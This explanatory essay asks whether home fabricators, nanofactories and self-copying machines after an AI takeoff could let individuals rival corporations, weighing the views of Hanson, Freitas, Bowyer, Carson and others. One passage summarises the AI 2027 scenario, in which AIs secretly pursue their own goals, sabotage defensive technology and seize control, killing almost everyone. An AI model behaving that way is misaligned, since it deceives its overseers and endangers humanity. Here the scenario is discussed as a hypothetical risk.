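# Could personal fabrication and nanotechnology let individuals match corporations after an AI takeoff?

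## What it would mean for an individual to match a corporation

Personal fabrication means making finished goods at home or in a neighbourhood workshop with general-purpose, computer-controlled machines. Today's desktop 3D printers are a limited version. Some futurists expect that once AI speeds up engineering, far better machines will follow that could make almost anything a household wants, including copies of themselves. They conclude that corporations would then lose the advantage that factories give them. Others think corporations would stay ahead because much of their advantage comes from other sources.

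A household might own a machine that uses simple chemicals, supplied by pipe, to build whatever a design file describes, while a company owns a million identical machines. In what sense would the two be equal?

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists performance figures that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed for machines of this kind, including the assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). If every box took the full 10,000 seconds and ran day and night, the household would get between eight and nine kilograms of goods a day, or about three tonnes a year. The company would get more than 8,000 tonnes a day.

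Three tonnes a year is probably more than most families could use in clothes, crockery, furniture, phones and spare parts, so the household no longer needs the company for things like these. This is self-provision, the weakest sense of matching, in which a household can make the goods it needs. It does not extend to services, such as surgery, or to land.

A stronger sense is equal capability, meaning that an individual can make anything a corporation can, though in smaller amounts. Since the boxes are identical, the household seems to have this too, provided it has the same design files. Equal capability is real for small products, but the household's lower output means it has little practical value for very large ones. A 1.5-tonne car would occupy the household's box for nearly six months. A 100,000-tonne cargo ship would take it more than 30,000 years, while the company's boxes could produce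 the same mass in twelve days.

The strongest sense is equal power, where an individual can invent, produce and compete on the scale of a corporation. The household falls far short of this. It can build eight trial versions of a better one-kilogram pump a day. The company could build a million different versions in a morning, though a person or an AI would still have to think of them and test them. It could then sell the best one to everybody else in town.

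A household could catch up with the company by having its box copy itself, but only if it had feedstock, electricity and floor space for a million boxes and the company left its own boxes uncopied in the meantime. Drexler's figures also include production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, twenty doublings would turn one box into just over a million, enough to match the company's present count, in two days and a few hours.

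People who argue about this often switch between different senses of "matching" a corporation. A family that grows all its own vegetables is self-sufficient in vegetables, but no supermarket chain considers it a competitor. Similarly, an argument that home machines will make people materially comfortable may well be right, but it does little to show that individuals will have as much power as corporations.

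### What a takeoff is, and whether one has begun

The futurists usually add the condition that an AI takeoff happens first. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and then the rest of technology, so that decades of progress take years or less. AI systems write code and run experiments for AI developers, which helps them build the next systems sooner. Those systems do the same work better, so the process repeats, and at some point developers also apply them to robots, materials and medicine.

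Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. The best evidence on the first half of the loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Largely because of the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI systems will be good enough at research for a company to prefer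 them to the best human team working without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below a half. Before the assessment came out, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

All of this concerns AI research, but a personal fabricator in a garage also requires the second half of the definition to be met. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives reasons to expect that to happen later. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach millions of units. The note sketches three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then run robot factories that build more robot factories (doubling in about a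 year at first, on a tentative estimate), and finally use very small machines that can build a very wide range of structures.

If robot factories come before advanced nanotechnology, their owners will have used them for some time before any household gets a personal fabricator. That order is not certain. Forethought allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, without an industrial explosion first.

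### Which of these machines exist

Personal fabrication already exists in a limited form. A hobbyist can buy a 3D printer, a laser cutter or a small milling machine. These machines mostly make parts from a narrow range of materials, and a person then buys the motors and chips and assembles everything.

The box in the garage, by contrast, would depend on atomically precise manufacturing, which means building products by placing molecules in planned positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a solution and react when they happen to meet. In Drexler's proposal, as he described it to GiveWell, tiny devices would bind reactive molecules from the feedstock, and gearboxes and motors on the same scale would carry each molecule to the spot where it should react. A nanofactory is a proposed box-sized machine that would make large products this way. It would take in molecules made of common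 elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, follow a data file as a 3D printer does, and produce everything that modern industry makes and some things it cannot. Drexler does not claim that it could make every possible object.

Nobody has built a nanofactory. Researchers have pushed single atoms into patterns with microscopes and folded DNA into chosen shapes, but both are a long way from a programmable factory that makes large objects. In June 2015, GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible even in principle. An earlier review by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not treat them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do. The word "nanotechnology" is confusing here because it also covers existing materials, such as carbon nanotubes, that are not factories.

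In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson splits the radical forecast into five cumulative assumptions and considers what each would change. Atomic precision by itself brings new products, perhaps cheaper computers and tiny medical implants. The next assumption is that general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones. Hanson compares this with computers, which displaced most special-purpose signal processors even though those were faster and used less energy. Mass production made computers cheap, and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. A general-purpose plant would likewise have to save more on design and retooling than it wastes in time, energy and inputs.

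Under the third assumption, small general-purpose plants are in or near homes, so they must run, diagnose faults and make repairs with hardly any human help. The plants then become so cheap that they mostly sit idle, as home computers do. In the last scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

The household box needs all five. But Hanson describes the general plant as mature 3D printing, and most of the economic consequences he draws seem to come from machines being general, automatic and cheap. If so, a household could partly provide for itself without a nanofactory, and the failure of Drexler's proposal would not settle whether individuals could match corporations.

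A machine this useful would probably count as a general-purpose technology, economists' term for one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. A general-purpose machine is different. It can make many different things, as a bench-top mill does, but it need not transform the economy. The electric motor transformed most of the economy even though it does only one thing.

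### Where a corporation's technological power comes from

A company that makes washing machines has presses, moulds and assembly lines. It has designs, including drawings, control software and years of records on what broke. It has skilled staff, some of whom know why the last bearing failed. Its supply chain delivers steel, motors and chips when it needs them, and its finance lets it spend for two years on a new model before selling one. It also has legal rights, including patents, trademarks, safety approvals and the right to own property, sign contracts and sue. These rights can all outlast its founders.

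Factories and machinery favour large producers because they have fixed costs, which a producer pays once however many units it makes. Suppose the mould for a washing machine's plastic tub costs $50,000. For a company that makes a million tubs, the mould adds five cents to the cost of each. Someone who wants only one tub would have to pay the whole $50,000, so they buy a washing machine from the company instead.

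A cheap general-purpose machine reduces this advantage. It needs no mould, so the first tub costs about as much as the millionth. In Hanson's analysis of manufacturing plants in or near the home, the costs of transporting products and of production labour mostly disappear too. So does much of the supply chain, since a machine that builds motors and chips doesn't need suppliers for them. It still needs feedstock, energy and waste disposal, which other people own, and a household that relies on a single pipe depends on one supplier instead of many.

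Hanson lists design, plant set-up, marketing and regulation as fixed costs that would remain. Where home plants are so cheap that they stand idle, he expects design, marketing and regulation to make up most of the total cost, as they do for software and music. Copying a song costs almost nothing, and hobbyists make and share music freely, yet large firms still own much of the music that people pay for. Hanson expects home plants to bring hobbyist designers, open-source products and disputes over stolen designs, but he also thinks a company that owned the technical standards for such plants would hold "a commanding position in the economy".

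A nanofactory replaces the skilled workers who run the presses, but not the engineers who decide what the presses should make. Replacing the engineers would take AI, so a takeoff matters both as the means by which somebody invents the nanofactory and as a possible engineer for the household that owns one. A household without that engineer can still print other people's designs, but it needs both the engineer and the nanofactory to design and build its own products.

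Finance matters less when production equipment is cheap, but somebody would still have to pay for a new medicine's trials or a new aircraft's test flights before the first sale. Cheap equipment also doesn't change who holds the legal rights to a product. Those rights may even matter more, because once anyone can make the product, the right to stop people from making it becomes the main thing left to sell.

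A personal fabricator would replace almost all plant and production labour and greatly shorten the supply chain. That would be enough for individuals to provide for themselves if good designs were free or cheap. To match a corporation's capability, they would need all the designs, including those that corporations would rather keep to themselves. Matching its power would also require a substitute for its engineers, finance and organisation, which no manufacturing machine can supply.

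### Four views of the outcome

On the levelling view, once a home machine can make nearly anything, including another such machine, owning factories stops being an advantage and individuals can match corporations. On the coordination view, organisations stay ahead whatever machines each side owns, because many specialists who divide up the work can do what no single person can. On the capital view, whoever starts with more machines, energy, land and AI will use the new tools to get further ahead, so individuals will live more comfortably but fall behind in power. On the restriction view, manufacturers and governments will let households have such machines only with limits on what the machines can make, so a household's machine will never really be the same as a company's.

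These views disagree on four points of fact, and they do not all depend on the same ones. The levelling view depends most on what a small machine can make, and it fails early if the machine needs chips or alloys from a large factory. The coordination view is no weaker even if the machine works perfectly.

Access to designs and AI matters on every view of the question. If individuals can run AI as good as any company's, proponents of the coordination view have to explain why a thousand AI specialists working for one person would not count as an organisation. Without such AI, individuals could provide for themselves but not match corporations in other ways.

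The capital view depends on whether a lead lasts. Hanson thought self-copying plants could give a large and sudden cost advantage to the first commercial or military power to get them. The size of the advantage would depend on what production cost just before. Its suddenness would depend partly on how fast the plants copy themselves, since a one-month lead means little if copying takes a year but a great deal if it takes three hours. It would also depend on how far behind the rivals are and whether anyone has designs ready that exploit the lower cost.

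Finally, matching a corporation depends on what the law allows. Drexler suggested to GiveWell that builders could design nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Few people would object to excluding weapons, but the same kind of restriction could also prevent someone from making a patented pump or a second nanofactory.

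## The case that personal machines would remove the corporate advantage

The levelling view is mainly an argument about factories. In its full form it goes like this:

1. General-purpose machines become small and cheap enough for an ordinary household to own one.
2. They run on common inputs, such as piped gas, plant matter or soil, plus electricity.
3. A design costs almost nothing to copy.
4. The machines can make more machines of the same kind.
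5. So owning a factory stops being an advantage.

The machines' ability to copy themselves probably matters most, because it makes the price of the first machine almost irrelevant. Once one household in a town has a machine, its neighbours can get copies for the cost of the materials.

Few proponents hold every step, and they disagree about how much the conclusion gives an individual.

### Clemmensen and Hanson in 1996

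In September 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for futurists, debated the nanotechnology version of this argument. Hanson had written that the simplest expectation was an economy much like the existing one, with investors and costly factories, and that anyone who expected otherwise should explain why.

In *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Dan Clemmensen (1996) thought atomically precise manufacturing would probably make almost anything cheaper to produce at home than to ship from a factory. A person would need only a design, matter and energy. Matter would be "literally dirt-cheap", solar collectors would supply the energy, and he strongly suspected that the designs for a lavish life would become free. Anyone who wished could then leave the economy. He listed industries that would vanish, including manufacturing, construction, farming, energy, the transport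 of goods and most of banking. He was less sure about medicine and teaching.

For the individual, this is self-provision. Clemmensen's households don't become as powerful as corporations. The corporations shrink because their customers leave.

Hanson replied that companies also pay to retool, invent and market, an early version of his point about fixed costs. He later estimated, apparently from memory, that production, including the labour to run it, makes up about 15 per cent of US GDP. If that is roughly right, free production would leave most of the economy's costs in place.

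Clemmensen answered that a machine that can build its own tools can retool itself, and that people might swap inventions the way cooks trade recipes. He also weakened his claim about transport. He had first said that making something at home would cost less than transport alone, but now he said only that transport would cost more than the extra expense of making it at home. This is still enough for his argument. If a factory can make a chair for $8 and a home machine can make it for $10, the home machine is cheaper whenever delivery costs more than $2. But he called even this weaker claim a "gut feeling", and said that without a working example both men had only opinions.

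Hanson also thought that people who dropped out might be poor compared with everyone else, as someone who went to live in the mountains would be now. Clemmensen accepted the comparison but thought the gap would be smaller, and later added that the real difference was effort, since a mountain man works hard for modest comforts while the owner of a nanofactory would get better ones without effort. Hanson replied that only intelligent machines could make life that easy, so Clemmensen was describing a late stage of the technology. Private designs might also be far better than free ones. A household could still provide for itself, but these points make it harder to see how it would keep up with a company.

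A week into the exchange, Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, tried to write down everything the dream required. The device would have to turn local material into feedstock, scan an object, plan how to build it, retool itself, and repair or replace itself. Several other things would also have to be true:

- The device is smaller than a house and copies itself in under a year, using what an acre of land provides.
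- Nobody strictly enforces copyright on its design, yet somebody strictly and cheaply enforces property rights in land.
- Free designs are not much worse than private ones.
- Local production is nearly as efficient as distant, specialised production.

If all this held, most people who owned an acre would have a device within a hundred copying times. Hanson had little doubt that someone could eventually build one, but he doubted that the rest of the world would stay the same in the meantime. Other people's solar collectors might block some of the sunlight, a population explosion might leave less than an acre per person, taxes and defence might take much of what the acre produced, or people might prefer to live in cities.

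Hanson asked how likely all of these issues were to go the right way, but didn't give a number. If there were seven independent conditions, each 80 per cent likely, all seven would hold about one time in five. The real conditions are not independent. Clemmensen also pointed out that a machine with free designs doesn't need two of the device's abilities, scanning objects and working out how to build them. He otherwise agreed that these conditions "and more" had to hold. He thought the dream unlikely, though, because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive first. He set that case aside in his argument, which therefore doesn't cover a world after a takeoff.

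Clemmensen (2003) later warned in *Social Implications of Nanotech* that going from designs for hardware, such as computers and furniture, to designs for anything biological would take a huge amount of extra work.

In *Re: One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Rich Artym (1996) made the boldest claim in the exchange when he predicted a world where families have "the same kind of resources and capabilities as international corporations". His argument relied on machines copying themselves in minutes or hours, owners tunnelling through the Earth's crust for material, and copyright becoming unenforceable. He expected free designs to beat private ones, as he thought the free GNU compiler already beat its commercial rivals.

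Hanson did not take Artym's word for the claim about copyright, and asked how everybody could have unlimited land if everybody took as much as they could get. The compiler is better evidence, since it suggests that free designs can be excellent. But by Artym's account, thousands of developers supported the compiler's users, and a family with a nanofactory would not have that support at home.

### What one machine could do for a family

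Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, described a household nanofactory that weighs 10 kg, costs $4,400 and makes 1 kg of goods an hour from a piped gas such as propane or acetylene. He chose that price because a good large-screen television or a high-end refrigerator cost about as much in the United States at the time. If the machine runs half the time for ten years, it makes about 44,000 kg of goods, so the purchase price adds about $0.10 to the cost of each kilogram.

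Freitas estimated that a person uses 400 kg of non-durable goods a year, including 130 kg of food, so a household of four needs 1,600 kg. (The food figure looks low because it is roughly the weight of dry protein, carbohydrate and fat, with water added from the tap.) The machine makes 4,400 kg a year, which leaves 2,800 kg for clothes, furniture, appliances and cars. He expected diamond-like materials to cut the weight of a two-tonne car to 200 kg, so that remaining capacity could make fourteen cars a year, or one about every nine months if cars still weighed two tonnes.

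The purchase price is a small part of what the goods cost:

| Cost per kilogram of goods | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Feedstock, delivered to the house | 0.70 |
| Taxes, fees, licences and financing | 0.20 |
| The machine itself | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 |

In Freitas's comparison, a good pair of shoes cost about $100 a kilogram, a good laptop about $1,000, and bread and meat $3 to $5. His feedstock figure is the least certain part of the comparison. He called it optimistic, and home-delivered propane cost $0.90 a kilogram in December 2005. Acetylene, which theorists often assume as the feedstock, sold for about $18 a kilogram because the law requires special tanks to transport it. At that price, the home machine could still make shoes for much less than they cost to buy, but not bread.

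These prices also allow a rough test of Clemmensen's claim about transport. Propane cost about $0.31 a kilogram wholesale, $0.59 less than when delivered to a house. A large plant would keep most of that saving, so on feedstock alone the home machine would be cheaper only where delivering the finished goods cost more than $0.59 a kilogram. That seems likely for a single parcel and less likely for a week's groceries. A home machine supplied by a gas pipe would still rely on transport, because it would need about a kilogram of gas for every kilogram of goods it made.

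Clemmensen's household would avoid the gas company by using sunlight and local material. By Freitas's figures, an acre of solar panels would average about 50 kilowatts, and a kilogram of acetylene contains about 18.6 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy. If the family had to make its own acetylene, its acre could support at most about 65 kg of goods a day, or 23 tonnes a year. That is several times what Freitas's family needs, so Clemmensen was probably right that sunlight would be enough to live well on, at least for people with an acre. But it is a tiny fraction of what a large manufacturer produces.

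Freitas accepts only part of the levelling argument. He expects manufacturers and governments to lock nanofactories so that owners can't use them to make more nanofactories. By his figures, a company might build one for $10 and sell it for $4,400. The difference would cover showrooms, advertising, lawyers, insurance and some profit, so at least one corporation would still benefit from household ownership.

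If the lock failed, a 10 kg machine that makes 1 kg an hour could copy itself in ten hours, and its owner could have a million of them in a little over eight days. At $0.70 a kilogram, feedstock would cost about $7 million for building the machines and $700,000 an hour for running them all. Copying makes the machines cheap, but an individual who wanted to match a corporation's output would still have to buy materials on a corporate scale. Waste heat would also be a problem, since Freitas estimated that the Earth could take only about 10 kg of active nanomachinery per person, or one of his nanofactories each, before the heat caused ecological damage.

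The family would also still need an income. Services made up 58 per cent of US consumer spending in 2005. Freitas calculated that the share would pass 95 per cent after a twenty-year rollout if non-durable goods became five times cheaper, durable goods became a hundred times cheaper, and the price of services kept rising by 4 per cent a year. He also thought the machines could affect up to 40 per cent of workers, those in manufacturing, farming, and wholesale and retail trade. Some families would lose their wages even as goods such as shoes became cheaper.

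So Freitas's arithmetic makes a good case that individuals could produce their own goods if someone can build the machine, but it gives almost no support to the claim that they would be as powerful as corporations.

### Versions without nanotechnology

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, thinks people can start with ordinary tools. He has spent years spreading fab labs, which MIT Spectrum describes as facilities for making custom objects with computer-controlled machines. A writer for Scientific American was a little disappointed to learn that these early "personal fabricators" were rooms full of expensive equipment, but Gershenfeld doesn't think this matters much. In *Digital Reality* (2015), he said that a fab lab needed ten machines to turn a design into an object, and that in twenty years, or by 2035, a single pocket-sized machine would do the whole job.

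Gershenfeld holds that the machines will become small and general, and that people will send designs around as data. The publisher's page for his book, Raising Readers' *FAB*, adds that the home machines will make almost anything, "including new personal fabricators". In *Hope on the horizon*, he expected the technology to let anyone make almost anything anywhere, and to open up resources that had been scarce outside places like MIT.

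This is a claim to equal capability, qualified by the word "almost", but not to equal power. In the James Patterson shop's description of his later book, *Designing Reality*, the prospect of self-sufficient cities appears in the same sentence as a warning that digital fabrication could lead to massive inequality. A city is also much easier to make self-sufficient than a household, since it can keep many machines and the people who know how to use them.

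Others expected faster progress. A report on personal fabrication from the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2010) suggested that within a few years ordinary people might be able to make complicated objects such as integrated electronic devices at home. Sixteen years later, hobbyists still usually buy chips rather than make them.

Adrian Bowyer, the engineer who started the RepRap project to build a self-copying 3D printer, relied heavily on copying in his argument. His *Wealth Without Money* (2004) compares the proposed printer with an injection moulding machine that makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. The printer makes one comb and one copy of itself each day, and each copy does the same. After 18 days there are 262,144 printers, which together make more combs a day than the moulding machine. Zuckerman (2007), a report of one of Bowyer's talks, gives the moulding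 machine's price as at least $40,000.

In Bowyer's account, copying would also let owners improve the printer's design, much as breeders turned wolves into labradors. Owners would share their improvements, and an old machine could make a new one to the latest design. If a supplier tried to lock them into special materials, owners would redesign the machine to do without those materials. A starch crop on a few tens of square metres would supply plastic.

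The comb calculation is correct, but it depends on outside parts and labor. Bowyer left motors, chips and several other parts to ordinary suppliers, and people would assemble the machines by hand. On the eighteenth day alone, people would have to assemble 131,072 new printers and obtain the motors and chips for them. Bowyer chose this design as an achievable first target and expected later ones to need fewer kinds of bought parts.

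Bowyer accepts every step of the argument, with that reservation about copying. He mostly promises people making things for themselves. They would make a vacuum cleaner from a downloaded design instead of buying one, and workers would come to own the means of production without a revolution. Workers would depend less on employers, but he doesn't say they would rival them. He also notes that a company, as well as an individual, could turn one machine into any number. If a comb company can grow its machines exponentially too, households gain no special advantage from making combs this way.

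Kevin Carson, a writer on decentralised economies, makes an argument that doesn't depend on self-copying machines. In a passage reproduced in *DIY Industrial Revolution* (drewt333, 2010), he says that the factory system arose when production moved from inexpensive general-purpose tools to expensive machinery, which only the rich could afford and which they hired everyone else to work. He argues that cheap computers and garage-scale machine tools have now reversed this, and that in industries such as software a person can produce work of the same quality at home as at the office.

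*The Homebrew Industrial Revolution: A Low-Overhead Manifesto* (Carson, 2010) centres its case on low overhead. A workshop with no debt and little rent can wait for orders, while a company with an expensive plant has to keep it running. People can also share tools. The chapter *The Small Workshop, Desktop Manufacturing, and Household Production* points out that even in the 1970s, when small machine tools cost much more in real terms, a cooperative could spread the expense over many users.

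Carson claims that small producers can match large companies' capabilities in some industries, and he expects them as a group to do more than match them. According to the summary by C4SS, the think tank that published his study, neighbourhood workshops, household businesses and online networks will come to dominate an informal economy as the formal one "stagnates and decays". That forecast depends on the decay as much as on the tools. If large companies stay healthy, cheap tools could give many people a decent living without changing who dominates the economy.

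An undated essay on the website Dercuano gives the most careful account of what self-copying machines would change without nanotechnology. Machinery would become so abundant that nobody would count it as wealth, much as a brewery doesn't measure its wealth in yeast. The growth rate would depend on how long a machine takes to copy itself and how long it lasts. If machines usually break before finishing a copy, their number falls over time. Once they last several times as long as copying takes, extending their life further adds little to growth. The author's target is a machine that copies itself in 24 hours and lasts eight days.

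The essay also gives a reason to doubt that power would be equal. If machines become abundant, the other inputs to production become more valuable. The author expects information and energy to become plentiful in turn, but land and labour are harder to copy. A corporation that lost its advantage in machines could still own a lot of land.

### Levelling as a policy

The Dercuano author ends by urging that everyone should have access to self-copying machines and the knowledge to use them, so that people don't depend on the owners of machinery for jobs. Unlike Clemmensen, the author treats levelling as something people would have to bring about.

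In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make that case for AI. The curse is that once AI can replace workers, governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine prefer to spread AI widely, a step they call "diffuse", while building defences against its misuse. They think the alternative remedy, putting all powerful AI under a single authority, would bring on the curse.

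They split diffusion into two stages. In the first, developers build tools that make people more productive, instead of agents that replace them. This gives many people and small firms time to gain skills, data and a stake in the AI economy. In the second, people can rarely compete with AI through their own work, so each person has AI systems that closely follow their judgement and earn money for them.

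Local control matters in both stages. Drago and Laine want open-weight models, cheap fine-tuning and eventually a powerful AI chip in every home, largely because of price. If an AI system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can use it to replace an employee, but most individuals can't afford one. Competition from open-weight models would bring such prices down. For physical production, they hope that the data and fine-tuned models for manufacturing robots will stay spread among many small owners, but they admit that one big breakthrough in getting robots to generalise could prevent this.

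Drago and Laine rely mainly on two steps of the levelling argument, cheap general tools and cheap copying, and apply both to AI models. They don't assume home nanofactories or machines that copy themselves, and they don't promise that any individual will match a corporation. They aim for a balance of power across society. Because they expect better tools to widen the gap between the most talented people and everyone else, they also want redistribution.

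They thought people would keep an economic role for at least a few years. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but if progress has sped up since then as much as CNA reported, that role may end sooner than they expected.

Drago and Laine draw on Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Buterin supports defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He applied the idea in a July 2025 essay responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the scenario's worse ending, one superhuman AI gains control of the economy and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

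Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers and leaves everyone else roughly where they were. If technology can cure ageing by 2029, he argues, other people should have far better defences by then too. He thinks cleaner air, immediate testing and stronger immune systems could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty. New manufacturing methods would let communities make much of this equipment locally, without global supply chains. Each person would also have a locally run AI, loyal to them, that helps them resist manipulation by a stronger one.

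To defend themselves, individuals would need personal or local fabrication, cheap designs and an AI that isn't far behind the best. They wouldn't need to match an attacker's power, only to make an attack likely to fail at least in part, which Buterin thinks would be enough to deter it. He considers it increasingly risky to oppose open-weight AI on principle, because spreading technology widely helps to prevent one actor from getting far ahead.

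Kokotajlo agrees with this argument about open-weight AI, shares the worry about building a single dominant AI, and accepts that slower progress would leave more room for defence. But he disagrees about who would make the defensive technology. In his scenario, the leading companies buy, absorb or crush their rivals in 2028, and their AIs secretly have goals of their own. Those AIs would then design most of the new technology and withhold or sabotage anything that might stop them, so the loyal home AI and the protective home machine would either never arrive or have faults that nobody could find.

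He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thinks a six-month lead is probably too much. Tom Davidson replies in the comments that six months might be fine, because spreading physical infrastructure takes years.

If factories and defences take years to build, as Davidson expects, people whose AI is six months behind the leader's can still prepare in time. But machines that copy themselves in hours would take away that time and could give their first owners the sudden lead that Hanson described, which is a problem for the levelling view.

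## The case that coordination and division of labour keep organisations ahead

Supporters of the coordination view compare a household that owns a nanofactory with a company that also owns nanofactories and still has its specialists and its worldwide suppliers and customers, whereas those who hold the levelling view usually compare the household with the same household today.

### Self-sufficiency and the division of labour

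Hanson generalised the argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001). He thought futurists kept predicting more autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, than people would choose. His examples include nanofactories, space colonies and private legal systems.

Hanson wrote that until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Then people in towns took up specialised trades, and later whole towns and regions specialised. Goods now come from distant factories, which use parts from other distant factories. He argued that the benefits of specialising far outweigh the cost of all this transport, partly because specialists who work near one another are better at improving their speciality.

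He accepted that small isolated producers were becoming more capable. But small producers who trade are improving too, and he expected them to stay well ahead. Suppose a family living off its own land produces $5,000 worth of goods a year, while a family that works and trades in a city earns $50,000. If new technology makes both ten times as productive, the first family lives as well as the second used to, but the second now earns $500,000.

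Hanson doubted that many people would choose self-sufficiency, though he did not claim it was physically impossible. He compared it to an easy life on a tropical island, which few of the people who dream of it ever move away to live. He also suggested that self-sufficiency appeals to people because human minds evolved in small tribes. That may explain why some people believe in home factories, but it is not evidence about whether the factories would work.

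The argument applies better to a family on an island than to a household with a nanofactory. In Hanson's nanofactory world, feedstocks, designs and people still move around, but trade in parts and finished goods mostly stops. Somebody who prints designs by a million strangers still relies on the division of labour, so the essay gives little reason to expect that person to fall behind. Its point that people need one another could hold even if they didn't need corporations.

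Even so, a company may benefit more from these connections. In 2008, during a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson reposted parts of the essay. A commenter replied that the main issue was companies like Google, which take knowledge from the rest of the world but keep some of what they build with it to themselves. Such a company could use its own designs as well as every free design available to a household.

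### How much free manufacturing would save

Hanson's essay puts manufacturing at 15 per cent of US GDP, as his emails did, and the plant and machines for it at about 5 per cent. Atomically precise manufacturing by itself could make only the plant and machines cheap, so it would save at most about $5 of every $100 that Americans spend. A nanofactory that also ran itself would make all of manufacturing cheap except raw materials and product design, and might save up to $15. Incomes would then buy about 18 per cent more.

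In a 2003 email, Hanson used 15 per cent again, this time as manufacturing's share of the cost of most consumer goods, and attributed about a third of that to physical capital. Because the earlier figure was a share of GDP rather than of a product's cost, it's safer to treat both as rough estimates.

Manufacturing now makes up roughly a tenth of US GDP, so making it free would make incomes go only about 11 per cent further, which seems to strengthen Hanson's point. But that share understates how much households could stop buying, because home machines would also replace imported goods, which GDP excludes, and some of the work of warehouses, lorries and shops. Freitas's estimate that nanofactories could affect up to 40 per cent of workers is much higher partly because it includes farming and trade.

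### What each of Hanson's five assumptions adds

In his five nanotechnology scenarios, Hanson worked out what people would still be paying for as the machines improved.

Atomic precision makes new products possible and, according to Hanson's 2003 draft, also allows thorough recycling of waste. It does not favour small producers, since a company can use it as easily as anyone else.

General plants have to save more than they waste. Hanson treats their generality as a matter of degree, so one plant might make most consumer goods, another most household furniture, and another just most kinds of mattress. More general plants can use workers with less specialised skills, and they make it cheaper to vary or replace a product. This should help small designers, who could pay a nearby plant to make a few hundred units instead of building their own plant.

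Local production also involves nearly complete automation. In a home, nobody is on hand to clear a jam or notice a bad batch, so someone has to plan for those problems in advance. Hanson wrote in the 2003 email that this might make designs cost a lot more. If so, some of the labour saved in production would be needed in design instead.

Over-capacity requires machines cheap enough to sit idle most of the time. An extra chair then costs only its materials, energy, waste disposal, marketing and regulation. Without spare capacity, even a household that owns its machine has to give up making something else to make a chair. Hanson pointed out that today's factories could also make an extra unit cheaply if they had spare capacity, but their owners run them close to full.

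He imagined companies then selling a few lifestyle packages. Even a family that owned its factory outright would pay a company most of its income for the right to print from a huge range of clothes, furniture, food and cars, and would still have to buy the materials. To offer these packages, sellers of designs would have to merge or coordinate closely, and stop customers from sharing the designs.

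Hanson saw self-reproduction as one route to over-capacity, and mass production might be another. If a self-copying plant costs much more to design than an ordinary one, ordinary plants may already be plentiful when it appears. The self-copying plant would then change much less than proponents of the levelling view expect.

### Why cheap production favours the most popular design

Suppose a large company and a small one each spend $20 million developing an electric bicycle, $15 million on engineering and $5 million on crash tests and certification. The large company sells a million copies and the small one sells 100,000. A factory can make the bicycle for $400. At Freitas's estimate of $1 a kilogram, a home machine could make the 15 kg bicycle for $15.

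| Cost per bicycle | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $20 | $200 |
| Total with factory production at $400 | $420 | $600 |
| Total with home production at $15 | $35 | $215 |

The small company's bicycle costs $180 more than its rival's with either factory or home production. That gap makes it 43 per cent more expensive with factory production and six times as expensive with home production. Development's share of the large company's cost also rises, from about 5 per cent with factory production to 57 per cent with home production.

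The large company could now charge $100 and make a good profit, while the small company would lose money at that price. Or it could spend ten times as much on development and still have the same cost per bicycle as its rival. Either way it would probably attract more buyers, which would lower its development cost per bicycle again.

But the advantage depends on how many people copy the design, and the design need not belong to a company. If volunteers give away a bicycle design that is just as good, its users pay only $15. A hobbyist who designs one for fun has no development cost to recover. So fixed costs are a much more serious problem for somebody trying to earn a living by competing with a large seller than for somebody who just wants a bicycle.

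### Whether one machine could make everything

Hanson mostly assumes in these scenarios that the machines work. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, doubted that a machine could easily become independent of the economy around it. To copy itself unaided, it must be able to carry out every operation needed to make each of its parts. If it can make 99 per cent of them, making the last 1 per cent may take new tools, which have parts of their own. Szabo warned that adding these tools might leave the machine with more parts it couldn't make than before.

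Szabo pointed out that bacteria can copy themselves but none is self-sufficient, because each depends on the food web around it. The simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly. He thought there was probably a basic trade-off between generality and speed, and expected very fast machines that made one class of products but could not copy themselves.

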